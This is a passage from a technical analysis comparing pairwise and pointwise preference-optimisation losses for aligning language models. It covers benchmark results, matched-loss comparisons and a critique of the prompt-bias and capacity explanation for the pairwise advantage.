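| SFT only | – | 22.16 | 23.99 | 71.62 | 40.06 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 30.17 | 32.78 | 87.33 | 54.72 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 29.96 | 32.27 | 86.57 | 54.16 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 28.92 | 31.48 | 85.85 | 54.46 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 29.66 | 32.77 | 86.90 | 55.03 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28.37 | 30.81 | 87.17 | 50.52 |
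| NCA | Pointwise | 28.61 | 30.79 | 86.93 | 50.31 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 29.36 | 30.97 | 87.61 | 51.21 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 29.03 | 30.78 | 83.86 | 51.21 |

At 7B, the pairwise and pointwise methods overlap, and the pointwise Cal-DPO and ASFT score higher than the pairwise SimPO. At 14B, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one, with averages of 32.3% for pairwise and 30.8% for pointwise. This 1.5-point gap is small compared with the methods' gains of 7 to 9 points over SFT.

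The pairwise methods' advantage at 14B comes mainly from two of the six test sets. They lead by 3.8 points on MATH500 and by 3.1 on AMC23, a set of competition problems easier than AIME. Pairwise and pointwise methods are level on GSM8K, where Cal-DPO scores highest, and no method exceeds 3% on AIME. The loss type therefore mattered where the models solved between a quarter and a half of the problems, and made little difference where they solved nearly all or almost none.

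Because the differences are smaller here, the limits of the search matter more. At 14B, seven of the eight methods did best at the lowest learning rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried. SimPO did best at the largest β they tried (20), and Cal-DPO at the smallest (0.00001). A wider search could plausibly move some of these averages by a large fraction of 1.5 points.

### Changing only the loss type

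The eight methods differ in more than loss type. APO-Zero, for example, has no logarithm around σ, and Cal-DPO pulls each score towards a fixed target. Only ORPO and ASFT form a matched pair, with the same score, length normalisation and logistic function. On Llama 8B, ORPO leads ASFT by 7.4 points on both AlpacaEval 2 LC and ArenaHard.

Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more matched pairs for the mathematics task. In both, the pairwise loss was $-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$ and the pointwise loss was $-\log\sigma(s_w)-\log\sigma(-s_l)$.

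They took the first score from *AlphaPO* (2025), by Gupta and colleagues:

$$r_\alpha=\frac{\beta\,(1-p^{-\alpha})}{\alpha}$$

Here $p$ is the answer's length-normalised probability, and α changes the shape of the score. As α approaches 0, the score becomes β times the average log-probability per token, which is SimPO's score. The second score comes from f-DPO, which generalises DPO by replacing the usual KL penalty with other divergences. Its forward-KL version gives the score $-\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$.

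| Score | Model | Pairwise | Pointwise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds-ratio (ORPO and ASFT) | 7B | 29.66 | 29.03 | 0.63 |
| Odds-ratio (ORPO and ASFT) | 14B | 32.77 | 30.78 | 1.99 |
| AlphaPO | 7B | 29.45 | 29.22 | 0.23 |
| AlphaPO | 14B | 31.58 | 29.23 | 2.35 |
| Forward-KL | 7B | 26.73 | 26.43 | 0.30 |
| Forward-KL | 14B | 28.39 | 27.50 | 0.89 |

The pairwise version does better in all six comparisons. For AlphaPO and forward-KL, the difference at 7B is no larger than the variation between seeds, so the evidence for the pairwise version comes from the 14B model.

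These two scores may also put the pointwise loss at a disadvantage. Neither score can rise above zero, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. The pointwise loss gives the chosen answer a weight of $1-\sigma(s_w)$, so this weight never falls below one half, however probable the answer becomes. A pairwise loss avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Adding a constant to the scores could have given the pointwise loss a more sensible zero point, but Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test this. The comparison of ORPO with ASFT does not have this problem because it uses log odds, which can be positive or negative.

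### Does the score matter less than the loss type?

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice of score is secondary. The results agree for the odds-ratio and reference-ratio scores, since ORPO performs about as well as DPO and IPO on Llama 8B and on mathematics.

The forward-KL results, however, show that a poor score can lower results more than a pointwise loss does. DPO and the pairwise forward-KL method use the same loss and differ only in the score, yet DPO is ahead by 3.4 points at 7B and 4.4 at 14B. Changing the loss type while keeping the forward-KL score lowers the result by less than one point. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried only one learning rate for forward-KL at 14B, which may explain part of the gap, but they also note that earlier work had found this score weaker than DPO's. The claim that the score is secondary holds for the two scores used by the eight methods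 but not for scores in general.

Even for those two, the evidence is limited, because it comes only from ORPO and ASFT, which both normalise by length. An advantage of the odds-ratio score could have cancelled out a disadvantage of normalisation, or the reverse. But normalisation does not explain the gap between the loss types. Among the methods that use the reference-ratio score without normalisation, DPO and IPO average 27.5 on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B, while APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO average 23.2.

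### Other objections

Gorbatovski and colleagues also write that, after tuning, every method performs similarly to DPO or worse. This fits poorly with their 8B results. ORPO leads DPO by 1.4 points on the LC win rate, which could be noise, but by 4.9 points on the raw win rate (28.59 against 23.69), where the standard deviations are about 1.3. SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points on ArenaHard. But DPO averages higher than ORPO across their three best configurations, and is the best method on mathematics at both sizes. It would be more accurate to say that no method consistently beats DPO.

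This still counts against some earlier claims of superiority. *AlphaPO* reported an LC win rate of 45.4% for its method on Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared with 42.1% for SimPO and 39.2% for DPO. In the mathematics experiments, the pairwise AlphaPO method scored 31.6% at 14B, close to SimPO and 1.2 points below DPO. AlphaPO's earlier lead did not carry over to these experiments, but the tasks differ, so the new result does not refute the old one.

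The chat results depend on model judges. *Triple Preference Optimization* (Saeidi et al., 2024) attributes a large discrepancy between its ArenaHard results and those in the SimPO paper to the use of different judges. The choice of judge matters less within one study, where every method has the same judge, unless that judge gives higher scores to a style that pairwise losses encourage. The MT-Bench results, which use a different judge, and the mathematics results, which use none, make such a bias a less likely explanation for the chat results.

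All the results also come from fixed preference pairs collected before training. Gorbatovski and colleagues say that their conclusions do not automatically apply to online training. In their summary for general readers, they are more cautious than in the abstract, writing that pairwise methods "tended to work better", especially on tasks of medium difficulty.

### A separate study of 20 DPO variants

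*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports a similar comparison with more losses and smaller models. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model with DPO and 19 other methods, using five seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems, and the main test was accuracy on 1,319 other GSM8K problems. Because there were 19 comparisons with DPO, Li counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0026.

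No method was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. ORPO came first with 53.9%, but its p-value of 0.013 did not meet the threshold for significance. Li's ORPO kept its SFT term, and SFT alone reached 54.4% in a separate set of runs, so the lead may have little to do with the preference loss. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse, at 38.2%.

The SimPO result probably reflects its settings. Li did not tune each method, and ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5. At those values, the chosen answer meets the margin only if its average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by $\gamma/\beta=5$. A typical token in the chosen answer would have to be about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected answer, which is hardly achievable. The best ratio $\gamma/\beta$ that Gorbatovski and colleagues found never exceeded 0.8.

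Li does not sort the methods into pairwise and pointwise, but by the definition used for the eight methods, Cal-DPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) are pointwise, as is APO if Li used its Zero form. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad. Cal-DPO scored 52.2%, KTO 50.5% and APO 48.1%, with DPO's score between the highest and lowest of these. The study therefore shows no advantage for pairwise losses at this size, much like the LC results for Llama 3B.

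Li also compared four of the preference methods at several sizes. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent. The strict measure counts an answer only if it has the expected format, while the flexible one also accepts other formats.

| Method | Loss type | 0.5B strict | 1.5B strict | 3B strict | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
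| IPO | Pairwise | 34.50 | 52.24 | – | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 | 80.97 |
| KTO | Pointwise | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 | 82.49 |

SimPO goes from last place in the smaller models to first at 7B, and Li concludes that rankings from small models do not predict those from larger ones. KTO beats DPO at 1.5B and 3B but comes last at 7B, which would fit pairwise methods having an advantage only in larger models. But KTO is just one pointwise method, the comparison uses one test, and the order depends on how the answers are scored. On the flexible measure at 7B, SimPO falls to last place, behind KTO.

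Li found that a software bug had fed the data to the model in the same order for every seed. Li repeated the main runs at 1.5B with the bug fixed, and the ranking held. In the comparison of 20 methods, however, Li reports that 12 methods each had exactly the same final training loss with all five seeds. This is hard to reconcile with the variation in accuracy listed for every method, and it leaves some doubt about how many independent runs the significance tests used.

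Li's null result supports the view that most claimed improvements over DPO shrink under a common protocol. It is much weaker evidence about loss type. ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a 1.5-point difference, the size of the pairwise advantage on mathematics at 14B. Li also used GSM8K as the main test, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found the two loss types level on it even at 14B.

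## Why pairwise losses might do better: the prompt-bias explanation

Pairwise losses had a clear advantage on Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B, but little or none in the other experiments. Gorbatovski and colleagues explain this pattern using the average score a model gives the answers to a prompt. A pointwise loss can fall when this average changes, even if the ranking of the answers stays the same. They hypothesize that training then uses part of the model's capacity to adjust the average instead of to rank the answers.

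### Prompt bias and the total score gradient

The prompt bias is the model's average score over the answers that the dataset contains for a prompt $x$:

$$b_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_x}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

Here $q_x$ is the distribution of those answers. For a prompt with one preference pair, the prompt bias is $(s_w+s_l)/2$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. This average carries no information about which answer is better.

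The total score gradient measures whether a loss gives training a reason to change the prompt bias. It is the sum of the loss's derivatives with respect to all the scores for one prompt:

$$G_\theta(x)=\sum_{y}\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_\theta(x,y)}$$

If every score for the prompt rises by a small amount ε, the loss changes by about $\varepsilon\,G_\theta(x)$, and the prompt bias rises by ε.

A pairwise loss has the form $\phi(s_w-s_l)$. Its derivative is $\phi'(s_w-s_l)$ with respect to $s_w$ and $-\phi'(s_w-s_l)$ with respect to $s_l$. These derivatives sum to zero for every pair, so they also sum to zero over all the pairs for a prompt.

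A pointwise loss has the form $\psi_+(s_w)+\psi_-(s_l)$, and its derivatives add up to $\psi_+'(s_w)+\psi_-'(s_l)$. Nothing forces this sum to be zero. For ASFT it is

$$G_\theta(x)=\beta\big[\sigma(\beta s_w)+\sigma(\beta s_l)-1\big]$$

which is zero only when $s_w=-s_l$, that is, when the average score is zero. If the average is above zero, the loss pushes it down, and if the average is below zero, the loss pushes it up. Cal-DPO has the same balance point. Its pairwise term cancels, and its squared terms leave $2(s_w+s_l)$.

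For example, suppose the chosen answer has a score of 3 and the rejected answer a score of 2, with β = 1.

| | DPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the chosen answer's score | −0.269 | −0.047 |
| Gradient for the rejected answer's score | +0.269 | +0.881 |
| Total score gradient | 0 | +0.833 |
| Loss at scores of 3 and 2 | 0.313 | 2.18 |
| Loss at scores of 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.313 | 0.95 |

Training moves each score opposite to its gradient. DPO raises the chosen answer's score as much as it lowers the rejected answer's. ASFT barely raises the chosen answer's score and strongly lowers the rejected answer's, so their average falls. Moving the scores to 0.5 and −0.5 cuts the ASFT loss by more than half without changing their order or the gap between them.

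### The capacity hypothesis

Once a model has learned part of the ranking, it can improve further on the pairs it still ranks wrongly. Under a pointwise loss, it can also reduce the loss by shifting all the scores for a prompt, which Gorbatovski and colleagues call "unlearning" the bias. They argue that this shift takes up capacity, meaning roughly how complicated a function the model can learn, and that the effect depends on the difficulty of the task:

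- On a hard task, the model lacks the capacity even to unlearn the bias, so both loss types perform similarly.
- On a task of intermediate difficulty, a model trained with a pointwise loss can unlearn the bias but then has too little capacity left for the harder pairs, so pairwise losses do better.
- On an easy task, the model has enough capacity for both, and pointwise losses catch up.

In the first version of the paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation, that larger models can better exploit the training signal from pairwise losses, while small models lack the capacity to do so. Both explanations fit the finding that the gap is wider at 8B than at 3B, and at 14B than at 7B. Only the later hypothesis predicts that the gap closes again when a model becomes very capable relative to its task. The only evidence of this from real language models comes from the summarisation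 task, which used a 3B model and different data. No experiment increased the model size on one dataset until the gap disappeared.

### The toy experiment

To test the hypothesis, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained very small neural networks on artificial data. Each of the 2,000 samples had a "prompt", which was a random number between 0 and 1, and two "answers", each with a random quality score. They shifted each pair of scores to average zero. In the biased condition, they then added 0.9 to both scores whenever the prompt was below 0.5. The higher-scoring answer was almost always the preferred one.

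The network took the prompt and one answer's score as inputs and produced its own score for that answer. It had one hidden layer of 1 to 8 units. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained it with β = 1 and ran each configuration with 1,000 random seeds. DPO, SimPO and ORPO become the same loss when a plain score replaces model probabilities, so the comparison had two pairwise losses (DPO and IPO) and the four pointwise ones.

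Without the added bias, all the losses reached the same accuracy at every network size. With the bias, the accuracies of pairwise and pointwise losses overlapped at 1 unit, pairwise losses were ahead at 3 units, and the difference disappeared above 4 units. The pointwise losses removed more of the prompt bias at 3 units than at 1. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, and because the gap appeared only with the bias, the bias must cause it in this setting.

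The experiment is weaker evidence about capacity. One hidden unit is enough to rank these pairs correctly, with or without the bias, because it can output the answer's input score when that score is positive and zero otherwise. Errors in the smallest networks must therefore come from training that fails to find such a solution. A toy experiment in the first version of the paper also suggests a training failure. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that going from 1 to 3 units raised accuracy from 0.42 to 0.71 for a pointwise loss and from 0.44 to 0.89 for a pairwise one. The one-unit accuracies are below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, probably because some networks gave both answers the same score, which counts as an error.

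### Prompt bias in the trained models

For the real language models, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured prompt bias with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It compares how much the average score varies between prompts with how much all the scores vary:

$$\text{ICC}=2\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_x[\hat b(x)]}{\mathrm{Var}_{x,y}[r_\theta(x,y)]}-1$$

Here $\hat b(x)$ is the average of the two scores in a pair. The ICC is −1 if every prompt has the same average, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is between prompts. If the scores are 3 and 2 for one prompt and −2 and −3 for another, the ICC is 0.92. If both pairs change to 0.5 and −0.5, it drops to −1, though the ranking within each pair is unchanged.

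On Llama 8B, the ICC was higher for the pairwise methods, as the hypothesis predicts. On Llama 3B, the results were mixed for both chat and summarisation. The chat result fits the hypothesis, under which chat is too hard for the model to unlearn the bias. The summarisation result fits less well, because on an easy task a pointwise loss should remove the bias and still rank well, so its ICC should be clearly lower.

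The 8B result is also only a correlation. The pairwise methods had more prompt bias and better win rates, but this does not show that removing the bias lowered the other methods' win rates. The ICC also depends on the gaps within pairs. If the gaps in the example above widen from 1 to 5 while the averages stay at 2.5 and −2.5, the ICC falls from 0.92 to 0. A pointwise method could therefore have a low ICC because it separates the answers more widely. Gorbatovski and colleagues report the ICC only for the Llama models, although Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B would have provided two more tests.

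### Problems with the explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues classed Llama 3B chat as hard, summarisation as easy, and Llama 8B and Mistral chat as intermediate after seeing where the gaps were, without measuring difficulty beforehand. Nearly any real difference in quality would produce the same pattern, because scores cannot differ much when almost every answer succeeds or almost every answer fails. This is particularly clear in mathematics, where one set of trained 14B models shows no gap on GSM8K or AIME but a clear one on MATH500, even though the models' capacity is the same in all three tests. A better test would fix a measure of difficulty in advance, such as the SFT model's accuracy, and then vary model size on the same data.

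It is also unclear how much bias there is to unlearn. The reference-ratio scores in APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO start at zero, so there is no prompt bias at first, and the total score gradient is also zero. Any bias must develop during training, and these losses would have to limit that drift. "Unlearning" describes ASFT better, because its odds-ratio scores differ between prompts from the start.

Tuning β weakens the pressure on the average further. At Cal-DPO's best β on Llama 8B (0.0003), scores of −40 and −60 would give gradients of about −3,413 and +3,213. The part common to both is −100, about 3% of either gradient, and the rest widens the gap between the scores. For ASFT at its best β of 0.1, log odds of 0.4 and 0 give a common part of about 1%. The toy experiment kept β at 1, where the pressure on the average is much stronger. Even a small common part may matter in a language model,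 because answers to the same prompt resemble each other and their probabilities tend to move together.

Even a large total score gradient would not show that the shift uses up capacity. The proof concerns a change to the scores that Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge is hypothetical, and it does not establish how much of the network that change would require. Preference training on UltraFeedback was also short, at about 478 updates of 128 pairs each, so the number of updates seems a more likely limit than the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model.

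Another possible explanation is that pointwise losses concentrate less on wrongly ranked pairs. In the earlier example with scores of 3 and 2, suppose the labels are swapped, so the model ranks the pair wrongly. DPO's weight on the pair rises from 0.269 to 0.731. ASFT's weights change much less, from 0.047 to 0.119 for the chosen answer and from 0.881 to 0.953 for the rejected one. This explanation does not require the model's capacity to be limited, but the paper does not test it.

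### Pointwise losses with an offset

If prompt bias is the problem, subtracting it from the scores should help a pointwise loss. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, studied a loss that allows such a correction. It has the same form as the ASFT preference loss but uses the reference-ratio score, and subtracts an offset δ from both scores:

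$$-\log\sigma(\beta s_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(-(\beta s_l-\delta))$$

This loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, and Jung and colleagues derive the δ that minimises the error term separating the two. It is the pair's own average, $\beta(s_w+s_l)/2$, which is β times the prompt bias. Substituting it gives

$$-2\log\sigma\big(\tfrac{\beta}{2}(s_w-s_l)\big)$$

which depends only on the gap. A pointwise loss with a perfect offset for every prompt is therefore a pairwise loss.

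Jung and colleagues used a single δ for the whole dataset, a moving average over chosen and rejected answers. This removes an offset common to all prompts but leaves the differences between prompts, which the hypothesis concerns. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral 7B on two datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic-HH (human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness). The loss without δ did worse than DPO. Adding δ improved it in all four combinations of model and dataset, and it then beat DPO in two of them, including Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback.

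Much of that pointwise loss's disadvantage therefore came from a common offset, not from prompt-specific bias. However, Jung and colleagues used the same settings throughout, and tuning β for each loss might have removed some of the disadvantage without an offset.

KTO also has an offset, which *MR-Align* (2025), a paper applying KTO to factual accuracy, writes as the average KL divergence from the reference model over the dataset, so it too is the same for every prompt. The evidence on KTO is inconsistent. On Anthropic-HH, Jung and colleagues found that KTO improved on SFT by only about half as much as DPO did, while *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) found that KTO and NCA both clearly beat DPO. The latter study used a different model, Pythia-6.9B, tried several values of β, and asked its judge to consider conciseness, which would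 have counted against DPO's long answers. Neither study tests a separate offset for each prompt, which would be the most direct check of the hypothesis.

### When the chosen answer becomes less probable

Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing prompt bias is beneficial. One reason to control the average is that a pairwise loss can fall while both answers lose probability. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the cause gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. One small DPO update changes the log-probabilities by approximately

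$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is positive and the inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2=1$, $\|g_l\|^2=2$ and the inner product is 1.2. With $C=1$, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 0.2 and the rejected answer's by 0.8. The gap widens by 0.6, as the loss requires, but the chosen answer is now less probable.

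Averaging the two changes gives $\frac{C}{2}(\|g_w\|^2-\|g_l\|^2)$. DPO therefore changes the prompt bias whenever the gradients differ in size, even though its total score gradient is zero. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer had the larger gradient, which makes the average fall. In their runs on Reddit summaries, DPO tended to lower the probabilities of both answers.

Shared wording contributes to this effect. Yuan and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer became more probable when the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", but less probable when both answers continued with the same words. Its probability fell further when the continuation was longer.

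A pointwise loss can counteract such a fall. When the chosen answer scores −2 and the rejected one −3, with β = 1, ASFT's gradient is −0.881 for the chosen answer and +0.047 for the rejected one, so it mainly raises the chosen answer. But not every pointwise loss is guaranteed to do this, because the inner product affects every loss that raises one answer and lowers another. For KTO, Yuan and colleagues could not predict the direction in general, since it depends on how the user weights good and bad answers.

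The loss of probability matters most when the chosen answers are ones the model should produce, such as correct solutions in mathematics. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may not appear in the data. Guo and colleagues link this to a failure they observed on Anthropic-HH with β = 0.1, where DPO's answers became much longer during training while its win rate fell. KTO's answers also doubled in length, so treating good and bad answers separately did not prevent the problem.

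Their own method, PRO, has a version for preference pairs that keeps DPO's comparison but treats all the answers missing from the data as one additional answer. If both labelled answers lose probability, they move away from this additional answer, and the loss rises. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with each method at several values of β and report the best results:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 LC (%) | MT-Bench |
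|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.36 | 5.52 |
| KTO | 17.39 | 5.98 |
| NCA | 17.21 | 6.03 |
| PRO (pairs) | 20.21 | 6.06 |

DPO scores higher than KTO and NCA on AlpacaEval 2, which agrees with the advantage of pairwise losses in the larger comparison, but it scores lower than both on MT-Bench. PRO has the highest score on both benchmarks. Controlling absolute probabilities therefore did not lower quality here, even though Gorbatovski and colleagues class Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback as a task of intermediate difficulty, for which their hypothesis predicts lower quality.
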